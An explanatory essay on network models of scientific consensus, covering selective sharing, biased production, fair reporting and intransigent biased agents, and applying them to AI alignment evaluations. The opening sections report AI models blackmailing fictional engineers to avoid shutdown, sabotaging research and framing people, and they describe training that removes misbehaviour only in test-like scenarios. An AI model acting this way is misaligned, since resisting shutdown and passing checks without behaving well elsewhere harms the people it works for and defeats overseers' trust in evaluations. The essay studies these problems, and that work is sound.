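# Systematically misleading evidence in network models of science and apparently successful AI alignment

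## How network models of science treat evidence

Philosophers of science use network models to study how researchers come to agree, and how often they agree on something false. These models are computer simulations in which simple agents run experiments, share the results with some of their colleagues, and update their beliefs based on what they see. Even when all the agents are honest, the group sometimes settles on the wrong answer through bad luck. It can do much worse when the results are filtered before the agents see them. The agents may then become nearly certain of a falsehood even though every result they saw was true. The philosophers who built these models were thinking mostly of medicine and the tobacco industry. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem, because a method for making AI systems behave well can pass every test for reasons that have little to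 do with whether it works.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves that way, usually in a constructed scenario. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote fictional workplaces in which an AI model had files, tools and an opportunity to misbehave. An automated auditor ran a scenario 20 times per model, and another AI system sorted the transcripts into outcomes such as covert sabotage or compliance. Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they are poor evidence that it never happens. Under the type of interval that Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 16 percent in that scenario.

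An AI model can pass an alignment test and still misbehave in other situations. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of scenarios resembling the test and train the model on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model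 whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried quite different training data, a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. It lowered the test score just as far with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and this time the wider audit improved as well. Both kinds of training produced the same near-perfect score, so someone who saw only the score could not have known that just one of them did much for the model's behaviour in general. The network models start with an exact account of how much a run of passes should raise confidence in a method, for the simple case in which the evidence is not systematically misleading.

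### The model

The model comes from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), Bala and Goyal studied people who choose between actions without knowing their payoffs, and who learn from their own experience and that of their neighbours. One application is to farmers deciding whether to switch to a new crop. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The gambler does not know how often each machine pays out and can find out only by playing it (*Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023).

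In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, replaced the gamblers with scientists and the machines with rival methods. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) later used the same model to study propaganda in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, and their version has the simplest numbers. Option A is an established treatment that everybody knows succeeds half the time. Option B is a new treatment that succeeds at a rate of either .5 + e or .5 − e. Everybody knows the value of e, which is small, but the researchers have to find out which of the two rates is correct. In the simulations, B is the better option.

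Each researcher starts with a random credence in B, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that B is better than A. In every round, researchers with a credence above .5 try B n times, and those with a credence below .5 try A n times. Each trial, called a draw, ends in success or failure. The researchers then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, to update their credences on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. The researchers and their links form an epistemic network. In a complete network, all researchers see each other's results, while in a cycle each researcher sees only those of two neighbours.

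The rounds continue until every researcher prefers A, or until every researcher has a credence in B above a high threshold. Zollman set the threshold at .9999 and Weatherall and colleagues at .99.

The researchers always choose the option that currently looks better and never try the other just to learn more about it. They also learn only from their colleagues' results, not from their choices. If a neighbour suddenly dropped B, a perfect reasoner would suspect that the neighbour had seen bad results elsewhere, but these researchers don't. The 1996 working-paper version of Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* calls this way of learning "bounded Bayesian" and defends it as a way to keep the mathematics manageable.

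### What one study does to a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of c corresponds to odds of c/(1 − c), so .5 is odds of 1, .75 is odds of 3 and .99 is odds of 99. A researcher updates on a study by multiplying the odds that B is the better option by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if B is better divided by its probability if B is worse.

Suppose a study of B has x successes in n draws, and therefore n − x failures. If B is better, each success has a probability of .5 + e and each failure a probability of .5 − e. If B is worse, the two numbers change places. Dividing the one product by the other leaves

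new odds = old odds × ((.5 + e)/(.5 − e))^(2x − n)

The exponent 2x − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The order of the draws does not matter, and neither does which researcher made them.

In a study of 10 draws with e = .05, the fraction in the brackets is .55/.45, or about 1.22. With six successes, the exponent is 2, so the study multiplies the odds by 1.49 and moves a researcher from a credence of .5 to .60. With four successes, the exponent is −2, so the multiplier is .67 and a researcher who starts at .5 drops to .40. The table shows the middle of the range of results and the probability of each.

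| Successes in 10 draws | Multiplier on the odds | Credence, starting from .5 | Probability if B is better | Probability if B is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | .31 | 7% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.67 | .40 | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.00 | .50 | 23% | 23% |
| 6 | 1.49 | .60 | 24% | 16% |
| 7 | 2.23 | .69 | 17% | 7% |

A single study of this size is weak evidence. When B really is better, only about half of ten-draw studies favour it, while about 23 percent are neutral and 26 percent favour A. A result that is obtained honestly and without error but favours the false view by chance is called spurious. Spurious results are less common in larger studies, and with 100 draws their share falls to about 13 percent. They are also less common when the difference between the options is larger. If B succeeded 70 percent of the time, only 5 percent of ten-draw studies would favour A.

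Multiplying the odds means adding the exponents, so a researcher's credence depends on a running tally of successes minus failures. The average ten-draw study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, which adds one to the tally. A tally of 23 raises a researcher's credence from .5 to just above .99. Spurious results slow this increase, but the honest majority outweighs them in the long run, as long as someone keeps testing B.

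### Why a wrong belief in A lasts and a wrong belief in B does not

That condition fails if every researcher comes to prefer A, because nobody then tests B. Draws from A succeed half the time whether B is better or worse, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds on B. Without informative results, the researchers' credences stay the same.

Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers whose credences in a new treatment are .33, .49, .51 and .66. The two with credences above .5 test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of .4 if the treatment was better and .6 if it was worse, so the chance of getting both was .4 × .4, or 16 percent. After the four pool their results, their credences are .18, .30, .32 and .46. All of them now use the old treatment, and no one tests the new one again. Sharing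 the results contributed to this, because the researcher who started at .66 would still have been at .56 if she had known only her own result, and would have run another test.

The odds formula gives the size of the danger in the simplest case, a lone researcher who draws once a round, with e = .05 and B the better option. From a credence of .6, three more failures than successes end the testing, and the probability that this happens at some point is (.45/.55)^3, or about 55 percent. From a credence of .9, it takes eleven more failures than successes, and the probability is about 11 percent. Most of the harm comes from early bad luck, since a researcher who has already seen many successes can keep testing through a bad run. Groups are safer than individuals but can still settle on the worse option. In Zollman's simulations of six researchers, with success rates of .5 and .501, between a tenth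 and a fifth of the runs ended with everyone on the worse option, and better-connected networks generally did worse.

Even with an unlimited supply of early tests, a society can abandon the better action. Bala and Goyal considered an infinite line of agents, each of whom sees only the agents on either side, and found that this society settles on the better action. They then added a "Royal Family", a small set of agents whom everybody observes. With this addition, the whole society had a positive probability of abandoning the better action, even if everyone had initially favoured it. A run of bad results in the Royal Family reaches every agent at once and can outweigh the good results that each has seen locally.

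Suppose instead that B is the worse option and the researchers overrate it. They keep testing it, and since it succeeds 45 percent of the time, the tally falls by an average of one every ten draws. The lone researcher with a credence of .6 will give up B after 30 draws on average, and even one with a credence of .99 will do so after about 230. Zollman notes that when A is the better option, the group is certain to settle on it. Researchers who overrate B keep collecting evidence that corrects their mistake, but they stop collecting it if they wrongly reject B.

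Transient diversity is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rival options and then ends in consensus. It protects a group against early bad luck, because as long as some members still favour B, the group keeps getting results that could vindicate it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) re-runs Zollman's simulations with many other settings and concludes that the value of transient diversity is robust but the advice to communicate less is not.

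Suppose B is a new training method and A is a cautious alternative with a known record. A developer who wrongly gives up on B loses a useful method, while one who wrongly trusts B may release a system that misbehaves. The second error is more dangerous for alignment, but in the model it gets corrected, because the people who use B see it fail. If the training has removed failures only in the places where researchers look, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case, then more testing of the same kind produces more successes, and developers go on trusting B.

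### The assumption of an honest sample

The model is very simple, and its users disagree about how much it can teach us about real science. Zollman concedes that two of its assumptions are not harmless: that everybody knows the old option's success rate, and that the new option can have only a few possible rates. He reports that relaxing them leads to similar conclusions. According to *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, some critics hold that such abstract models must pass empirical tests before they can tell us anything about real research communities. Weatherall and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the model describes processes that could really occur, but that historical evidence has to establish whether they did. Likewise, a simulation can show what conditions would mislead a community of alignment researchers, but only evidence about that community can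 show whether those conditions hold.

The odds formula also assumes that the results reaching a researcher are an unbiased sample. Every result must be drawn from B's real success rate, and none can be more likely to reach the researcher because of the side it favours. The agents never check either condition, so they can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still end up confident and wrong. This can happen in three ways.

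True results can mislead when a reader sees only a selection of them. A reader who received only the ten-draw studies with four successes or fewer would see about a quarter of the researchers' studies when B is better. These results would be genuine, but they would all count against B. Weatherall and colleagues built their model around a propagandist who passes on results this way, but the selection need not be deliberate. Scientists who don't publish their null results have a similar effect. Because the missing studies exist, a reader who obtained the full record could correct the error.

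The draws themselves may be biased, meaning that the success rate in the studies differs from the one that matters. Seeing the full record doesn't correct this bias. Suppose a method works 45 percent of the time in real use and 55 percent of the time in tests. An average ten-draw study then has one more success than failure, and after 23 such studies a reader who started at .5 is 99 percent sure of something false. More data only makes the reader more confident in the error. In 2015, Holman and Bruner modelled this bias by adding an industry researcher to a network, whose results come from a different success rate than everyone else's. Training a model on scenarios that resemble its test can have the same effect without such a researcher, because it raises the test pass rate more than it improves behaviour elsewhere.

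Finally, selection among methods can skew the evidence. Researchers can often study a question in several legitimate ways, some of which give a particular answer more often than others. Weatherall and colleagues describe how a company can exploit this by funding researchers whose methods already suit it, a strategy that Holman and Bruner named industrial selection. In their example, industry funded studies that measured whether a class of heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these studies found the drugs highly successful. Studies that counted deaths later found that the drugs substantially increased them. The favoured researchers publish more and train more students, which shifts the balance of the literature even if nobody hides a result or changes a method. AI developers who put most of their effort into whichever training methods score best on their existing evaluations could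 cause a similar shift without meaning to mislead anyone.

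## How true results mislead when they are selected

Weatherall and colleagues took their main example from the tobacco industry. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Cigarette sales dipped for the first time in decades, according to O'Connor and Weatherall's *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*. Six months after the article, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six tobacco companies met in December 1953 and agreed to use science to counter such findings. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, officially to support research on tobacco and health, but its purpose was to cast doubt on legitimate science, according to Tobacco Tactics' online guide *Tobacco Industry Tactics*. In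 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. Sales recovered and grew for decades, even though the companies' own research had linked smoking to disease.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the industry's approach the "tobacco strategy". Weatherall and colleagues model two parts of it, neither of which requires anyone to falsify a result. In selective sharing, the industry passed on other people's true results, but only those that suited it. In biased production, it ran or funded its own studies and published only the favourable ones.

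The industry's internal documents show that it used both methods, but how much difference they made is harder to tell. Regulation might have come slowly anyway, because smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave large sums to politicians. Since we can't rerun history without the committee, one way to study the effect of these methods is to run a simulation with and without a propagandist.

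### Policy makers and a propagandist

The scientists in this model behave just like the researchers in Zollman's. Weatherall and colleagues added two kinds of agent.

A policy maker has a credence in B and updates it by Bayes' rule, but runs no tests. She hears from a fixed set of scientists, which can include just one or all of them, and she influences nobody. Her starting credence is a random number between 0 and .5, so all policy makers begin as sceptics about B, with an average credence of .25. A regulator who reads evaluation results for an AI model but runs no evaluations is in much the same position.

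The propagandist sees every scientist's results and can send results to every policy maker. He wants the policy makers to prefer A, the worse option. He never communicates with the scientists, so they learn exactly as they would without him.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and stopped each run when the scientists reached a consensus. They set aside the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong option, at most a tenth of the total. They report the policy makers' average credence when every scientist is more than 99 percent sure that B is better. If the policy makers are still wrong at that point, their error did not come from the scientists.

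### Selective sharing

In each round of selective sharing, the scientists who prefer B test it, and each policy maker receives the results of the scientists she consults. The propagandist then searches the whole community's results for studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded, and sends these to all the policy makers. Each policy maker updates on everything she has received.

Suppose ten scientists each test B ten times, and get 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 successes. The total of 55 successes and 45 failures is typical when B succeeds 55 percent of the time. A policy maker with a credence of .25 consults five of the scientists, who report 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 successes. Their studies have six more successes than failures, which alone would raise her credence to .53. But the propagandist also sends her the studies with 3, 4 and 4 successes, which have eight more failures than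 successes, so her credence falls to .18 instead.

The policy maker has seen one of those studies twice, once from the scientist who ran it and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues deliberately left this double counting in, because repetition gives evidence extra influence in real life too. When they removed it, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policy makers who consulted many scientists, but the results were otherwise similar. In the example, a policy maker who counted the repeated study only once would have stayed at .25, even though the scientists' evidence in that round clearly favoured B.

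Under a wide range of settings, the scientists converge on the truth over many rounds while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite. With the same settings and no propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs are highly accurate and lag only slightly behind the scientists'.

Weatherall and colleagues then varied the share of scientists whom each policy maker consults, in a community of 20 scientists arranged in a cycle, with ten draws per study and a success rate of .55 for B. Policy makers who consulted more of the community were harder to mislead. Next, they fixed the share at half and raised B's success rate. As the difference between the options grew, policy makers increasingly learned the truth despite the propaganda, because fewer studies favored the worse option. Medicine is vulnerable to such propaganda because human bodies vary so much that studies of a real effect often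 conflict.

Larger studies also protected policy makers. In a complete network of ten scientists, with a success rate of .55 and policy makers who consulted nine of the ten, the propagandist had almost no effect once the studies were large enough. But larger studies do not always give this protection. They usually produce fewer spurious results, though each one is more convincing, and if the options are almost equally good, spurious results can even become more common. With a success rate of .501, B fails more often than it succeeds in about 25 percent of two-draw studies, 37 percent of ten-draw studies and 45 percent of hundred-draw studies. This happens because small studies often end in a tie, which is useless to a propagandist, and larger ones seldom do.

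Weatherall and colleagues found that larger scientific communities often left policy makers with worse beliefs, even though larger communities produce more evidence and most of it points the right way. A policy maker has limited time, and if she keeps consulting the same number of scientists as the community grows, she gets no more evidence from them directly, while the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

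### The tug of war

The appendix to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* has an approximate formula for these effects. It treats a policy maker's credence as the object of a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist:

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

B(t) is her credence that B is better in round t. Y_S, the average effect of the scientists she consults, is always greater than 1, so it raises her credence. Y_P, the average effect of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If the product of the two is greater than 1, she moves towards the truth on average, and the propagandist only slows her down. If the product is less than 1, further research makes her more wrong.

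Both multipliers change with her current credence, because a credence cannot rise above 1. An average ten-draw study multiplies a credence of .25 by about 1.16 but a credence of .9 by only 1.02, so it is hard to see from the formula which pull is stronger. It is easier to use the logarithms of her odds, because the two pulls can then be added. The break-even figures below come from this calculation and do not appear in the paper by Weatherall and colleagues.

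Suppose every scientist tests B in studies of ten draws, with a success rate of .55. Each success adds the natural logarithm of .55/.45, about 0.20, to the policy maker's log odds, and each failure subtracts the same amount. On average, successes outnumber failures by one in each study, so each scientist she consults adds about 0.20 per round.

The propagandist can use a study only if it has four successes or fewer, which happens 26 percent of the time. Those studies average 3.03 more failures than successes, so each scientist in the community supplies an average of 0.79 surplus failures per round (0.26 × 3.03), whether or not the policy maker consults that scientist. Each surplus failure counts for 0.20, so the propagandist subtracts about 0.16 per scientist per round.

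If the policy maker consults k of the K scientists, her log odds change on average by

0.20k − 0.16K

She drifts towards the truth only if k/K, the share of the community she consults, is greater than about .79. If she counts no study twice, the propagandist can add only the unfavourable results of the K − k scientists she does not consult, and the threshold falls to about .44. Both thresholds stay the same if only some of the scientists are testing B, as long as they are equally common among those she consults and those she doesn't, because the pull towards the truth and the pull away from it shrink in the same proportion. Her initial scepticism affects how long she takes to reach near-certainty, but not which way she drifts.

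In a community of 20 scientists, a policy maker consults ten. In an average round, she sees ten more successes than failures from those scientists and about 16 more failures than successes from the propagandist. If her credence in the truth starts at .25 and every round is average, it falls to about .01 after three rounds. Without the propagandist, it would rise above .99.

The same arithmetic explains why adding scientists to a community can do harm. A policy maker who consults ten scientists drifts towards the truth if the community has 12 members and away from it if it has 13. The extra scientist is honest and does good work, but the policy maker hears about that work only when its results point away from the truth.

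The table gives the break-even share for other settings, with double counting.

| Draws per study | B succeeds 55% of the time | B succeeds 60% of the time | B succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 100% | 51% | 11% |
| 10 | 79% | 24% | 3% |
| 20 | 47% | 11% | Under 1% |

With five-draw studies and a success rate of .55, a policy maker who consults the whole community still drifts towards the false view, because she sees every unfavourable study twice. With ten-draw studies and a success rate of .7, consulting about 3 percent of the community is enough for her to drift towards the true view, so in most communities a single scientist would do. These results are averages, and chance can move a policy maker the other way for a while. The simulations also stop when the scientists agree, so policy makers do not always have time to reach the belief they are drifting towards. A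 slow consensus gives them more time, so its effect depends on the direction of the drift. This affects whether diversity protects a research community.

### Biased production

In biased production, the propagandist funds and runs his own tests of B in each round and sends policy makers only the studies in which B did badly. He uses the same methods as the scientists, and B has the same chance of success in his tests as in theirs. Policy makers see the scientists' results only through the scientists they consult. The studies he publishes are genuine, but they mislead because he withholds the others. Weatherall and colleagues point out that leaving results unpublished is common among researchers, who don't always consider it unethical.

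A propagandist with a larger budget can produce more misleading studies. Weatherall and colleagues model ten scientists running ten-draw studies, with a success rate of .55 and policy makers who consult half the scientists. The propagandist's studies are the same size, and they find that the more of them he runs, the less likely policy makers are to believe the truth. By the odds calculation, if all the scientists are testing B, he needs to run at least seven studies a round to outweigh the five scientists whom a policy maker consults. Those five contribute an average of five surplus successes a round, while each of his studies yields an average of 0.79 surplus failures.

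According to Weatherall and colleagues, having more scientists is always good for policy makers under this strategy. The propagandist no longer draws on the community's work, so he gains nothing when the community grows. A policy maker who consults half the scientists hears from more of them as the community grows, which gives her more evidence to weigh against the propagandist's. One who keeps consulting the same five scientists gains little directly, but the growth doesn't harm her as it would under selective sharing.

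The propagandist can also choose how to divide his budget. Suppose he can afford 1,000 draws of B, and B succeeds 55 percent of the time. If he published everything, policy makers would see about 550 successes and 450 failures, which is overwhelming evidence for B. He could instead run 1,000 studies of one draw each and publish only the failures. Policy makers would then see about 450 studies, and B would have failed in all of them. If he put all 1,000 draws into a single study, it would almost certainly favour B, and he would have nothing to publish.

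| Draws per study | Number of studies | Average surplus of failures in what he publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost 0 |

The propagandist can only publish or withhold whole studies. If he publishes a ten-draw study with four successes, he reveals those successes along with the six failures. If each study has only one draw, he can publish just the failures and hide all the evidence for B. Pooling draws into larger studies hinders him because he can't separate the successes from the failures within a study, and in a large study the successes outweigh the failures.

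The simulations confirm this for a propagandist with fewer draws, 50 a round, against ten scientists who run ten-draw studies and policy makers who consult all ten. The policy makers' final beliefs were worse when the propagandist's studies were smaller, and when he ran a few large studies he misled nobody. In the odds calculation, the scientists contribute ten surplus successes a round if they are all testing B. Fifty one-draw studies yield 22.5 surplus failures, more than enough to outweigh these, while ten five-draw studies yield only seven.

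The size of the scientists' own studies matters in the same way when the propagandist shares selectively. Weatherall and colleagues gave a community 100 draws a round and divided them among different numbers of scientists, for example two scientists with 50 draws each or ten with ten each. Policy makers did well however the draws were divided when there was no propagandist, but when there was one, they did worse as the studies got smaller. Dividing the draws among more scientists gives the propagandist more results to choose from, without reducing the total evidence for B.

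Selective sharing of true results is a reason to worry about how science rewards researchers. Universities judge scientists largely by how much they publish, and scientists have limited money, so they have an incentive to run many small studies. A later analysis that combines the studies can normally expose spurious results, but a propagandist can spread them first, or spread them to people who never read the analysis. Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving scientists more credit for statistically strong studies, even when they find nothing, and funding a few large projects. Alternatively, scientists could combine their small studies before publishing any of them. An AI developer who tests a model in hundreds of small scenarios can likewise publish either the combined result or only the scenarios that went well.

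Weatherall and colleagues argue that a propagandist often does better by selectively sharing independent research than by producing biased research, especially when the community is large and the question is hard. If all studies are the same size, sharing selectively from 20 scientists who are testing B gives him, on average, as many misleading results as running 20 studies himself, and it costs him nothing. Industry-funded research may also fail to produce the desired result, and readers may dismiss it because of who paid. They have less reason to dismiss an independent scientist's work, and it is harder for them to notice that someone has selected it.

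### Journalists who report both sides

People who don't mean to mislead also select evidence. University teachers and people who write review articles choose which studies to cover. Weatherall and colleagues looked at journalists who try to be fair by giving both sides of a controversy. The US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to do this from 1949 to 1987 under the Fairness Doctrine, and according to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used the policy to insist on coverage of research that favoured it.

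To model this, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist, who became the policy makers' only source of information. In each round the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats the last one reported for that side, or reports only the other side if there has never been one. They compared this journalist with one who reports two results picked at random from the whole community, and with one who reports everything. They ran the simulations on complete networks of 6, 10 and 20 scientists, with 5, 10 or 20 draws per study and success rates of .55, .6 and .7.

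Fair reporting never gave policy makers more accurate beliefs than random or full reporting, and it often gave them much less accurate ones. But whenever the scientists came to prefer B, the correct option, the policy makers also moved towards B, but more slowly. They did so because the journalist reports one study on each side, and the study that favours B is usually stronger.

With ten-draw studies and a success rate of .55, studies that favour B have on average about 3.6 more successes than failures, and studies that favour A have about 3.0 more failures than successes. A fair pair, with one study of each kind, therefore has only about half a success more than failures on average. The average surplus is two for two randomly chosen studies and ten for the full results of ten scientists who all test B. The fair journalist's readers thus learn about a quarter as fast as people who see two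 random studies, and about a twentieth as fast as people who see everything.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall's *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (2023) uses a different model, in which fair reporting can do lasting damage. Readers in this model estimate a quantity, such as the severity of hurricane seasons, instead of choosing between two options. The true values follow a bell curve. Society also has a "neutral" value, which people regard as normal but which may be wrong. A fair journalist pairs each event above the neutral value with one below it. If the true average is one standard deviation above neutral, the events this journalist reports average only about 0.4 standard deviations above it. More reports make readers surer of the wrong average. The two models differ because fair reporting weakens the evidence's lean without reversing it. The direction of the lean is enough to choose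 between two options, but an estimate also depends on its size.

Fair reporting can help readers in this second model. Journalists also exaggerate and prefer extreme events, which pushes readers' estimates away from the neutral value, and fair reporting pulls them back. Across the settings that Mohseni and colleagues tried, it reduced the average error for readers who accepted whatever they read. It increased the average error for readers with confirmation bias, who tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe. Fair reporting gives these readers a cluster of events on each side of neutral, and they drift towards the nearer one. Reporting only extreme events has a similar effect, and can send two readers with identical starting beliefs to opposite extremes. Exaggeration did not polarise readers in this way, although it was the only one of the three practices that involved falsehood.

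The usual proposal for replacing false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe it as giving each position the weight its evidence deserves. The journalist who reports two random studies comes close to this, because over time each side gets coverage in proportion to the studies that favour it. This journalist reports no more studies than the fair one, so the readers' advantage comes entirely from how the journalist chooses them.

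### What the model adds to the history

Weatherall and colleagues use the term "how-potentially" for what their model can show, which is more than a mere possibility but less than a full account of what happened. They argue that the model and the historical evidence together give strong reasons to believe that the tobacco strategy was an important cause of the long delay in regulating smoking.

The model shows, as the documents cannot, that selection can be enough to mislead policy makers without habit, corruption or fraud. Its policy makers have no fondness for cigarettes and take no money from tobacco companies, and they reason correctly from the evidence on the assumption that it is a fair sample. They reach the right conclusion when the propagandist is absent but the wrong one when he is present. The model also identifies conditions that historians might otherwise overlook, such as the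 size of individual studies and the number of scientists a legislator hears from.

The model is much weaker evidence that selection had this effect in the case of smoking. Whether the propagandist wins depends on the settings, and a modest change can reverse the result. With ten-draw studies, for example, raising B's success rate from .55 to .6 lowers the break-even share from 79 percent to 24 percent. To tell whether the propagandist would win in the case of smoking, someone would have to estimate how clearly a typical 1950s study pointed to harm, how large those studies were and what share of them reached policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues do not attempt this. They observe that medical data are often equivocal, which makes the settings in which the propagandist wins plausible, but the claim about tobacco still rests mainly on the historians' work. The recovery in cigarette sales fits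 their account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that smokers found it hard to quit.

The policy makers are also unusually easy to deceive. They treat the propagandist's studies as if he had picked them at random, and they never ask why all of them support the same conclusion. How well the model applies to real people therefore depends heavily on whether careful readers can correct for selected evidence. But real people also have weaknesses that the policy makers lack. They don't always reason correctly even from a fair sample, and they may trust a claim more simply because they have heard it often.

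In the two-option model, every study compares A with B, so a result can mislead only by favoring the worse option. Some of the tobacco industry's most effective evidence misled people even though it was correct. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee promoted the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Larger studies, which are a good safeguard in the two-option model, would only have confirmed his results. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn 2025) explains how such work can mislead a rational person. In one example, someone gives a probability of .6 to the claim that sugary drinks cause obesity. When she learns that obesity has risen, she raises it to .77, because the drinks would help explain the rise. She then learns that inactivity also causes obesity and lowers it to .63, because inactivity explains part of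 the rise. Each step is reasonable, but a company that chooses which causes she hears about can shift her suspicion from one cause to another.

Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, gave a simulated community the real global temperature records from 1950 to 2017. All the agents began with a credence of 1 percent in human-caused climate change. The scientists looked at trends over long periods, typically 15 or 30 years, while a minority of contrarians typically looked at only the last three years. Both groups used true temperatures, but the three-year trend fluctuates and sometimes points downwards, even though the long-run warming has been statistically detectable since 1989. Another 1,000 agents represented the public, who never saw the data and relied on what the other two groups told them. The contrarians delayed agreement among the scientists, who eventually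 became sure that the climate was changing, while the public remained undecided.

This resembles the history of climate opinion, as Lewandowsky and colleagues intended. A divided public is also closer to what the tobacco industry wanted than the near-certainty that the two-option model often produces. Using real data removes one of the doubts about the simpler model, whose success rates had to be invented. But besides selecting evidence, the contrarians in this model usually read each trend as smaller than it is, so the public's indecision cannot be attributed to selection alone.

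## What one biased source does inside a research community

The propagandist who selectively shares results misleads only policy makers. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner put a biased agent inside the research community, where its results reach the researchers themselves. The agent is intransigent, meaning no evidence changes what it promotes.

Their historical example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, and US regulators did not advise against its use in pregnancy until 1971. The *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a free handbook that more than half of busy doctors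 consulted daily in 1960, printed what manufacturers submitted. From 1947 to 1969 it recommended DES for threatened miscarriage without mentioning the contrary evidence. Sales representatives gave doctors the same message, and nothing the doctors told them could change it.

In the model, each doctor estimates the success rates of two drugs and gives all her patients the one with the higher estimate. Her estimate for a drug is roughly the share of successes among all the patients she has heard about and a few imaginary patients who represent her initial opinion. She counts her colleagues' patients the same as her own.

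A drug company reports to every doctor. It tests only its own drug, and its results come from the drug's true success rate plus a bias, b, which stands for the many subtle ways a manufacturer can tilt a trial. If the drug works 50 percent of the time and b is .03, the company's patients recover 53 percent of the time. Because the bias affects every trial, larger trials bring the company's figure closer to 53 percent, not the true 50 percent.

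### Why agreement on the better drug cannot last

Suppose the company's drug works 50 percent of the time, its rival works 51 percent of the time, and b is .03. All the doctors start with correct beliefs and prescribe the better drug, so the only new evidence about the company's drug comes from the company's own reports. Each doctor's estimate of that drug's success rate gradually rises from 50 towards 53 percent, and she switches to it once her estimate passes 51 percent.

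When she switches to the company's drug, she produces honest evidence about it again. Her patients recover 50 percent of the time, which lowers her estimate and those of the colleagues who see her results. If three doctors who see each other's results use the company's drug, the average of their results and the company's is 50.75 percent, and they start to go back to the better drug. But then the honest tests stop, and the company's reports start to raise the estimates again.

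As *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) points out, a long run of spurious results can in principle break up an honest community's true consensus in the standard model, but the probability of this goes to zero as the agents' credences approach 1. When the company is present, the doctors' initial confidence only delays their switch away from the true belief.

Holman and Bruner ran simulations of 2,000 rounds and measured how often six doctors used the better drug in the last 1,000. The doctors used it 42 percent of the time in a wheel, where five form a ring and the sixth is linked to all of them, and 63 percent of the time in a complete network. More links help here because each honest test of the company's drug reaches more doctors, so fewer of them have to run one. Zollman, by contrast, had found that honest researchers often do better with fewer links.

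A short calculation that is not in the paper comes close to both figures if the simulations used the success rates above. A doctor wavers between the drugs when she estimates the success rate of the company's drug at 51 percent, which happens when she sees two honest tests of it for every one by the company. In the complete network, everyone sees the same tests, so on average two of the six doctors must be using the worse drug, which leaves 67 percent on the better one. In the wheel, the doctor in the centre sees enough honest tests to stay with the better drug. A doctor on the ring sees only her own results, her two neighbours' and the centre's, so two in three doctors on the ring must be using the worse drug, which leaves about 44 percent of all six on the better one.

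A doctor has to see b/d − 1 honest tests for every one by the company, where d is the true difference between the drugs. With b = .08 and a difference of .01, she needs seven, so a community of six doctors can never supply enough. In a complete network of 20, tests by seven doctors could be enough for everyone. Adding honest researchers therefore helps against this kind of bias, but it can make selective sharing more effective.

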